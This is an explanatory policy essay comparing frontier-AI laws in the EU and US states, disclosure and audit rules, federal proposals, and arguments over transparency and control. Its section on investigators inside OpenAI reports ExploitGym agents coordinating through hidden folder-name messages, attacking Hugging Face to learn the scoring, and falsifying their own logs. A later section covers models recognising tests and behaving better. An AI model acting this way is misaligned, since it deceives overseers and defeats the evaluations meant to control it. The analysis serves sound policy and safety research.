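Laws also differ in how they combine thresholds. In the three American states, a developer that falls below either the compute or the revenue threshold avoids the fullest duties. In the EU, either meeting the compute threshold or being designated is enough to trigger them. The EU's approach leaves fewer gaps, while the states' approach lets a company know in advance whether the fullest duties apply to it. California has at least planned for its thresholds to become outdated, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise legislators on refining the law's scope.

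### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have been in effect since 2 August 2025, as The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, notes. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and inform companies that build on the model of the model's capabilities and limits. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform those companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

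The information for customers is the Act's main link between a model and its eventual setting. The benefits office's supplier could learn from it what kinds of input the model accepts and what its weaknesses are, but not how well the model sorts appeals, which only the supplier or the office can test.

A company that adapts a model doesn't usually take on these duties. Under the European Commission's guidance, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. An office that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand old letters uses far less than that. It would still be the provider of its fraud-flagging system, because the duties for that system depend on what it is used for.

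Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the later one on labelling, describes how to meet these duties. Under the code, the developer writes a safety and security framework that states which risks it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining how it tested the model and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

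These reports are mainly for the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where this helps reduce the risk. The office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

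### Published promises in California and New York

SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), relies much more on public disclosure than the AI Act does. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases one, giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Under the AI Act, developers disclose similar information to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under SB 53, large developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

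Large developers must also publish, follow and update a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the incident would happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This definition would not cover a model that led dozens of benefits offices to investigate immigrants unfairly, although such a model might do more harm than many individual disasters.

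According to a second analysis for the California Legislature, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from published documents but must explain what kind of information they removed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, so the risk of bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

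New York started with a more ambitious law. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It defined critical harm as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with the governor, the state dropped the ban and adopted California's template, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

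### Illinois adds an auditor

A published framework shows what a company has promised, but not whether its staff follow it. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require an annual outside audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

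The audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must be independent and suitably experienced, must get all the material they need, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

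The audit criteria are the weakest part. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that auditors check whether a company complies with its own framework. A company can therefore fail by skipping one test if it promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, but it can hardly fail if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing". The Swedish benefits agency's loose fairness thresholds had the same weakness. The audits could still expose a company that doesn't do what it says, and publishing the frameworks lets outsiders criticise the vague ones.

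According to the NYU centre, New York's RAISE Act at first contained a similar audit requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

Illinois also needs people who can carry out the audits, and two other states have started to prepare for that. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two Californian measures that work together. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the term American legislators use for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

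Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission on technology to study licensing such auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. DLA Piper describes another Virginia law, SB 384, under which officials evaluate whether a system of verification organisations is feasible and what effect it would have.

Researchers who studied New York City's bias audits had to search hundreds of company websites, and a register would have made their work easier. A register also gives the state a way to exclude auditors who do poor work. But being on a register doesn't make an auditor competent, so a lot depends on the standards that come out of SB 813. A ban on unregistered audits could also do harm if it is too broad, because reporters and academics whom nobody hired have done some of the most useful checks of AI systems. California would do well to limit the ban to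 audits that companies use to show compliance.

### What companies publish at present

The Transparency Index scores each company's public disclosures on 100 indicators, covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. An indicator might be whether a company discloses its main sources of licensed data, or the energy it used in training. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an example of a good disclosure.

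For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own transparency reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with the help of AI agents and checked every item by hand. They then discussed the scores with the companies.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
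| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, xAI (14), Midjourney (14) | 15 |

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On the resources used in development, these four companies earned about five times as many points on average as the others. Business customers may ask for more information before they sign a contract. All three companies in the bottom group were among the six that sent no report, so their scores may partly reflect how hard it was to find what they had published, though information that is hard to find helps the public little more than unpublished information does.

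The new indicators and newly included companies explain only part of the fall in the average from 58 to 40. Most companies that had also been scored in 2024 did worse in 2025, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37. Some companies stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, so readers could see that the model was far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the company gave no figure in 2025.

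Training compute is among the things companies disclose least, although every law in the table of thresholds relies on it. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a law should cover a model and have to trust the company or the regulator. Companies disclose much more about their tests, but often not in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

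Companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the code works, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The difference also came mostly from information on how people may use the models, while the largest gaps in disclosure are about training data and compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive to disclose or withhold information.

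The index counts only what is public, so a company gets no credit for a thorough confidential report to the AI Office. This limits the index's use for comparing laws. The index also can't show whether what a company publishes is true.

### What investigators found inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a standard disclosure can leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit security flaws in software. Early public accounts described agents breaking out to look for the answers. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

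OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages. They began leaving messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed that a grader would also read the transcripts of their thoughts and actions and reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had apparently not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive.

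In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent also falsified its own record by making it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small, but auditors now have to consider that the system they are examining, and not only the company, may have altered the logs.

None of this would appear in a list of a model's languages and intended uses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which companies seldom release. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but their questions about how it had put the data together, and the gaps they pointed out, led the company to invite them back twice and supply a fuller set. Staff writing a report alone would not have faced such questions.

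It is harder to say how much the public would have learned without the outsiders. OpenAI ran a parallel investigation, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes, and published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. It also depends on good relations with developers. The investigators admit they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Being open about this pressure makes the report more credible, but a law requiring companies to let investigators in would reduce the pressure. METR now wants independent researchers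 to lead or review inquiries into serious incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

California's reporting rule might not have covered the attack. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody would count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts are a good argument that this happened, but a company's lawyers could argue the opposite.

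The agents also achieved things together that none could have managed alone. A compute threshold measures the compute used to train a model, so it doesn't distinguish one copy from 700 cooperating copies.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. A model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it. The ExploitGym agents, for example, detected that they were in a test and tailored their records to the grader they imagined. Published results from such tests describe how the model behaves when it detects an evaluation, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

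The formula for clean trials shows how much this can matter. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. But if it behaved well on 90% of the tests because it recognised them as tests, only the other 300 are informative about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 100. Those 300 may also be unrepresentative, since the tests a model fails to recognise could be the simplest ones.

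Some test results remain useful even when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A dangerous answer is still a warning, and a model that can't solve a problem after serious efforts to make it try probably lacks the ability. Recognition mainly weakens reassuring results about behaviour. Evaluators can make a test more informative by drawing its cases from real use, looking for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning and internal activity, and comparing the results with monitoring after release. Transparency reports should state how often the model appeared to recognise the tests, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a better score reflects a safer model or one that is better at recognising tests.

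### Proposals to stop a model

Disclosure laws let a company release a model that it has honestly described as dangerous, as long as no other law forbids it. California legislators tried to close this gap with SB 1047, which would have banned the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York then dropped its own ban. As of December 2026, bills in the US Congress would revive the idea.

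| Federal proposal | Status | Who checks the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced in March 2026 | The public, from what developers disclose | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
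| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue emergency orders |

The first of these bills would require developers to publish their training methods, data sources, known risks and evaluations, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act 2026*. The other three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Leaving those laws in place is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors presented the July version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear how a developer would know in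 advance what might get a model blocked.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research that uses AI. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act's emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not begin until mid-2028.

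In July, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced a fifth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Those means would be needed under any of the other bills, because an emergency order has no effect on a system that its operator can't reliably stop.

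The main argument for letting a regulator block a model's release is that some harms are too large or too fast for a later fine to help. Such a power would also give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release. But the regulator may delay a model that would have helped doctors or software developers, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Its decisions would rest largely on tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Licensing also creates a risk of political favouritism, which clear published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce but not remove.

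On balance, the case for an emergency power is stronger than the case for licensing every advanced model. A regulator needs evidence of a particular danger to issue an emergency order, while under a licensing system it must judge every release correctly and on time. But the power is useful only if the regulator finds out about the danger, which depends on incident reports, outside testing and staff who are free to speak. A stricter law would therefore still need the disclosure duties.

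Federal practice already goes further than federal statute. Hashim and colleagues write that licensing under the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. An administration can make such a demand faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also drop the demand just as quickly.

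### Regulating the model, the use or the company

The strongest reason to regulate the model is that correcting it once protects every customer. If a language model readily gives instructions for making a pathogen, it makes little sense to ask each school and law firm that uses it to fix the problem. The developer also has skills and access that small deployers lack. But rules for the model can't establish whether it is accurate enough for benefit claims, and they are much less effective once the developer has released the weights for anyone to download and modify.

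Rules for how a model is used suit harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair selection of claimants. They also leave harmless uses alone, so a developer doesn't have to restrict a model for everyone because one customer might misuse it. Their weakness is that they don't apply until someone puts a model to a particular use, and by then the developer may have finished training it, used it internally for months and sold it to thousands of customers.

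Rules for the company cover decisions that don't belong to any single model or use, such as how well it protects its weights and whether its staff can report concerns. They would also suit cases like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test that involved an unreleased model along with others. A rule that applied only on release, or only to high-risk uses, would not have covered that model. The Transparency Index makes a related argument for measuring companies, since their incentives and decisions shape the technology. However, company size is a poor guide to danger, and rules that apply only to the largest firms leave out a small, reckless firm with a capable model.

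The three approaches address different harms, so a legislator can combine them. For the benefits office, the sensible division would make the language model's developer responsible for general safety testing and security, and the office responsible for testing on its own claims and for how investigators treat a flag. This works only if the two share information. If the developer finds that an update has made the model worse at reading handwriting, the office needs to know before the next batch of appeals arrives. The AI Act requires developers to keep their customers' documentation up to date, but a revised document helps only if the supplier passes it on and someone at the office reads it.

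## Whether transparency should stand alone or be tied to control

A duty to keep documentation up to date could rest on a principle of transparency that applies everywhere, or it could make sense only where someone can use the information to correct the system. The Council of Europe's treaty joins transparency to oversight, while the OECD lists transparency separately. But most arguments for either arrangement come from philosophers and legal scholars.

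Their dispute is partly about why transparency matters and partly about how to write the duty. Someone can value information about AI only for its uses and still want a duty to provide it even where there is no regulator. Similarly, smoke alarms are useful only because they let people leave or call for help, but a building code can sensibly require them in a village without a fire brigade.

### What institutions owe the people they judge

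In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify teachers who performed poorly. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and those teachers could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a right to an explanation from institutions that hold power over them.

Vredenburgh counts a demand as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, if no alternative would protect that interest equally well, and if the burden of meeting it is tolerable. Here the interest is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and contest mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as the benefits office that handles a family's claim for parental allowance.

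The explanation has to state the rule and the reasons for it, so that people can judge whether the rule is fair and whether the institution applied it correctly. To plan ahead, they also need to know what tends to produce the result they want. Alice's bank could tell her that it favours applicants with low debts relative to their income, because such people usually repay their loans. This differs from telling her that €200 less debt would have changed the model's output. Vredenburgh prefers facts about what makes people repay, partly because applicants who act on them become better borrowers rather than just getting a better result from the model.

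Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that audits already produce evidence of unfair treatment, with less burden on the institution. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles such cases. Most applicants don't have this kind of help, and would not know what a red score measured or why an employer shouldn't use it. They would need the employer's reasons before they could recognise that they had grounds to complain.

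A harder objection is that a simple explanation may leave out what mattered, an accurate one may be too complicated to use, and one written for each individual would be expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a general description of the rules, with free expert help for those who need it. Such a description can be enough to reveal a mistake. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the system would assign them 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights and conclude that they had claimed too much during the months without work. A claimant who knows the method can spot this mistake without seeing any code.

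That example favours Vredenburgh because the faulty rule was a simple division. For a complex model, the institution would have to build a simpler model that approximates it, and the approximation may be wrong about the case in dispute. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to MINT Research's summary of the 2025 paper, they accept that explanations are sometimes useful but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

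### Notice, and regulators that don't act

Those objections have little force against the more modest duty to tell people that a system exists and played a part in a decision about them. Giving notice takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Seth Lazar, in a paper summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, argues that those who govern must do so in a way that people can widely know about and, if necessary, challenge. The Swedish parents couldn't challenge a risk score they had never heard of. Control depends on notice too, since an inspectorate can't choose to examine a model it doesn't know an agency uses.

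A separate duty is also useful when the regulator is ineffective. A regulator may lack money, or it may serve the firms it is supposed to supervise. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, cites a 2021 European Parliament report in which 21 data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money and equipment to work effectively. If the law lets only such an authority demand information, nobody gets any. Some claimants will demand it if they can, and a newspaper or a court may then do what the authority failed to do.

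Making transparency a separate principle can free people from relying on one particular authority, but someone still has to enforce the duty to disclose. The reporters in Sweden had a legal route to information but faced three years of refusals. The duty would have helped them more if a court could have ordered disclosure quickly.

### Why critics tie transparency to control

Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue in *The ethics of information transparency* that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition rather than an ethical principle, meaning that it can help or hinder principles such as accountability, safety and privacy. Their evidence is that disclosure is often ethically neutral, as when a computer notifies its user of a new email.

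Turilli and Floridi argue that disclosure matters only because of its connection with other principles. Safety depends on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to bursting, drivers had to learn of the danger. Privacy, by contrast, requires limits on who may see or use information. Disclosure can also damage the principles it is supposed to serve. They give the example of Enron, whose published accounts were readable but false. They conclude that an organisation should disclose how it produced its information as well as the information itself. The benefits office would then have to publish any accuracy figure together with the test that produced it.

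This explains well why transparency is valuable, but it is less convincing as an argument against calling transparency a principle. A promise can also concern something trivial, but that doesn't rule out keeping promises as an ethical principle. Even if transparency only enables other principles, a legislator may have reason to require it separately, because nobody can predict which of those principles a given piece of information will serve.

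*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency, several of which bear on control. Disclosure may have no effect on those with power, and people who see a bad practice continue after its exposure may become more cynical. An organisation can hide a damaging fact by releasing it among thousands of irrelevant pages. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable groups to hostile authorities, and it leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do.

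The benefits office could run into each of these problems. It might publish 800 pages on its fraud model, and a parent with a sick child would have to read to page 612 to learn that the model performs badly on seasonal income. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, conclude that there is no algorithmic accountability without a "critical audience", and such a parent is unlikely to be one. These limits are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't show that letting the office keep the 800 pages secret would be better for the parent, since a claimants' organisation might read them.

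*"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (Zalnieriute, 2021) examines transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. It argues that technology companies promote transparency to divert attention from their power and how they use it, and that debate then turns to minor procedural matters that are unlikely to change anything. Aula and Erkkilä add that companies can resist regulation by appealing to transparent markets, while citizens' groups appeal to transparency to demand regulation.

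This danger is greatest when companies choose what to disclose. Suppose the benefits office publishes a friendly video about its fraud model and withholds the selection rates for men and women. It could claim to follow a vague principle of transparency, but it would break a rule requiring it to publish those rates by a certain date. Zalnieriute's criticism is therefore a reason to make the duty specific, whether or not it stands alone. It is also a reason for legislators to be suspicious when an industry offers disclosure in exchange for dropping a ban, as the last-minute changes to New York's law on frontier models illustrate.

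### Proving that an office followed its rules

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, though many people assume that control requires opening up the system. Even experts have trouble predicting from code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the developer trained the model, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data.

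Publication also leaves people with a doubt that it can't remove. A claimant may read the office's rule for random checks and still wonder whether the computer picked the claim or an official singled it out. Kroll and colleagues want the office to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that it announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. Their method combines several tools from cryptography. In the benefits office it could work like this:

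1. Before it handles any claims, the office publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the rule from it and the office can't change the rule later without being caught.
2. For random checks, the office draws its numbers by a procedure that neither it nor the claimants can manipulate.
3. After each decision, the office issues a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the result follows from the committed rule and the claimant's data without revealing either.
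4. If a dispute arises, a court can order the office to open the envelope and compare the contents with the commitment.

Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants have to trust that the draw was random. They say the approach can also prove some facts about the content of a rule, for example that a lender's system ignores race. With such a proof, the benefits office could keep its fraud signals secret and still show that it treated a politician's cousin like everyone else.

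Computing these proofs takes a lot of computing power. An undated summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes later work that lets an auditor query a model without seeing inside it. Its developers called the work a first step and had not yet scaled it beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical method. An office that uses a large neural network to flag claims could not have relied on it.

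Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the approach, which is that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. The Australian system could have passed every test of procedural regularity while sending mistaken debt notices to thousands of seasonal workers, because it made the same error each time. Someone would have had to see the rule or its results to object.

The method still requires some transparency. The office has to announce that it has a rule and publish the commitment, and claimants have to know that they can ask for a proof. Kroll and colleagues have shown that control may need much less disclosure than people expect, but they have not shown that it needs none.

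### Robbins on explicability

Some lists of AI principles include explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. A 2018 framework for AI ethics by Luciano Floridi and colleagues added it to four older principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The framework presented explicability as the principle that enables the other four.

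Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), objects to requiring that all AI be explicable, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on who or what makes it. Someone refused a bank loan needs reasons whether a person or a neural network made the decision, but nobody needs reasons for how a program sorts holiday photographs, however opaque the program is. The requirement would therefore sacrifice useful systems in cases where an explanation has no value.

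The catch in Robbins's title applies to decisions that do need explaining. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if we already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. If we don't know, the explanation doesn't help us. Either way, requiring explicability makes the use of machine learning pointless.

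The catch is weaker than it looks, because people can know which considerations may count without knowing how much weight each should have. A bank may be sure that income, debts and past repayments are all acceptable but not know how to combine them into a good prediction. Machine learning can find the weights, and the bank can then use an explanation to confirm that nothing else influenced the result.

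People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. If a model that reads X-rays relies on a label printed in the corner by one hospital's machine, a doctor can reject that reason without knowing how to write a program that diagnoses pneumonia. An explanation can expose a factual mistake too, such as an outdated address.

Robbins's first point is sound, and it supports scaling the duty to explain according to what is at stake. It doesn't count against a duty to tell people that a model was used. Even if nobody can explain the model, Alice has reason to want to know that it was used in refusing her loan, because she can then ask for a person to review her application.

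### When disclosure changes nothing

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, take a position between the two sides. They agree with Turilli and Floridi that transparency is valuable for what it makes possible, and write that it "follows rights". If a law gives claimants a right to appeal, they need the information to make one. But Busuioc and colleagues reject the conclusion that transparency has failed whenever disclosure leads to nothing. Disclosure is only the start of accountability. Someone has to use the information to question the organisation, which then has to justify itself and face consequences if its justification is poor. If those later steps don't happen, the remedy is to strengthen them rather than disclose less.

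Busuioc and colleagues describe journalists, academics and advocacy groups as fire alarms that can alert a parliament or a court on behalf of the people affected. The Swedish case unfolded this way, though it took years. Aula and Erkkilä are less confident that such groups have the means they need. They find that debates on algorithmic transparency have so far produced no institutions through which civil society could control how organisations use AI.

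The theory of Busuioc and colleagues risks becoming impossible to refute if every disclosure that changes nothing counts as a failure of accountability, because no evidence could then count against transparency. One way to tell a failure of transparency from a failure of accountability is to ask whether the information was true, on time and specific enough for a competent reader to act on. The Swedish inspectorate's finding of unequal treatment met that standard, but the agency rejected it, so accountability failed. In New York, job applicants couldn't tell whether the audit law covered an employer, because they never learned how much weight the employer gave to its software. That was a failure of transparency, and a tougher regulator would first have had to get the missing facts.

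Busuioc and colleagues also distinguish disclosure, which gives people access to records such as minutes, data sets or case files, from communication, which gives them an account written by the organisation that holds the records. They worry that AI policy is replacing disclosure with communication under the name of explainability. The organisation decides what goes into an explanation and has an interest in looking good, and often no outsider checks the account against the system.

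The worry is reasonable, because the Swedish agency said its selection harmed nobody and the case records showed otherwise. Records are also harder to slant than a summary. But most claimants can't use 6,000 case records, and a claimant with a deadline next week needs a paragraph in plain language. The sensible arrangement is to give the claimant an explanation and give someone else the records to check it.

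Some of their criticism of the AI Act is out of date because it addressed the draft. They expected information under the Act to be limited and mostly closed to the people affected. The adopted version added registration by public bodies and a limited right to an explanation, but the public still can't see the technical file.

Söderlund helps explain why the two sides so often talk past each other. The thesis separates four meanings of AI transparency:

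- As a stand-alone objective, it means complete and undistorted knowledge of a system. Söderlund considers this unattainable, since even developers can't fully predict how a model will behave on new data.
- As a governance ideal, it means a balance in which each group gets what it needs and legitimate secrets stay protected.
- As a governance tool, it means particular legal provisions, such as a right of access or an authority's power to demand documents.
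- As a "floating signifier", it is a word that people fill with whatever meaning suits them.

"Stand-alone" here does not mean "listed separately." Someone can support a separate duty of transparency without believing that anyone will know everything about a neural network. Many of the limits that Ananny and Crawford describe are objections to treating transparency as complete knowledge, whereas Vredenburgh defends transparency as a tool, so both can be right. The companies Zalnieriute discusses benefit from "transparency" being a floating signifier, a term with no fixed meaning, because they can promise it without committing themselves to any particular disclosure.

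Söderlund favours tying transparency to control. In this view, rights for individuals remain relevant, but information for oversight bodies matters most, because one claimant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions. This is convincing for unequal selection, but less so for an error such as an outdated address, which the claimant may notice long before any authority does. Söderlund also reports that many authorities lack the means to do their job, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

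### A two-by-two test

If transparency is worthless without control, publishing information should achieve nothing where nobody has the authority to order a correction. If transparency has value of its own, publication should make some difference even without such an authority, and it might add something where one exists. The table sorts cases by whether information is public and whether an official body can act on it.

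| | An official body can order a correction | No official body can |
|---|---|---|
| **Information is public** | Los Angeles restaurants after 1998, with a hygiene grade at the door | Makers of facial analysis software named in a public audit |
| **Information is not public** | The same restaurants before 1998, when inspectors' scores were not on display | An unannounced fraud model with no supervisor |

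The best evidence on what publicity can do without official power behind it comes from audits of facial analysis software. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe, and their paper named the companies. The programs made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

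| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, though no regulator had ordered them to. This is evidence against the claim that transparency achieves nothing without control. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had higher error rates than any of the companies that were, which suggests that being named made the difference. But nobody had measured those two earlier, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies may also have trained their software to do well on this kind of photograph, which would not guarantee similar gains on the street.

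The result may not carry over to public services. Microsoft and IBM had reputations to protect and customers who could buy from someone else, so they faced pressure even without a regulator. A benefits office has no competitors, and the people it serves can't go elsewhere. The case therefore shows that control can come from a market, but it doesn't show that information is enough without outside pressure. A lower error rate also doesn't settle whether anybody should use facial analysis at all, which is the kind of question Zalnieriute thinks transparency pushes aside.

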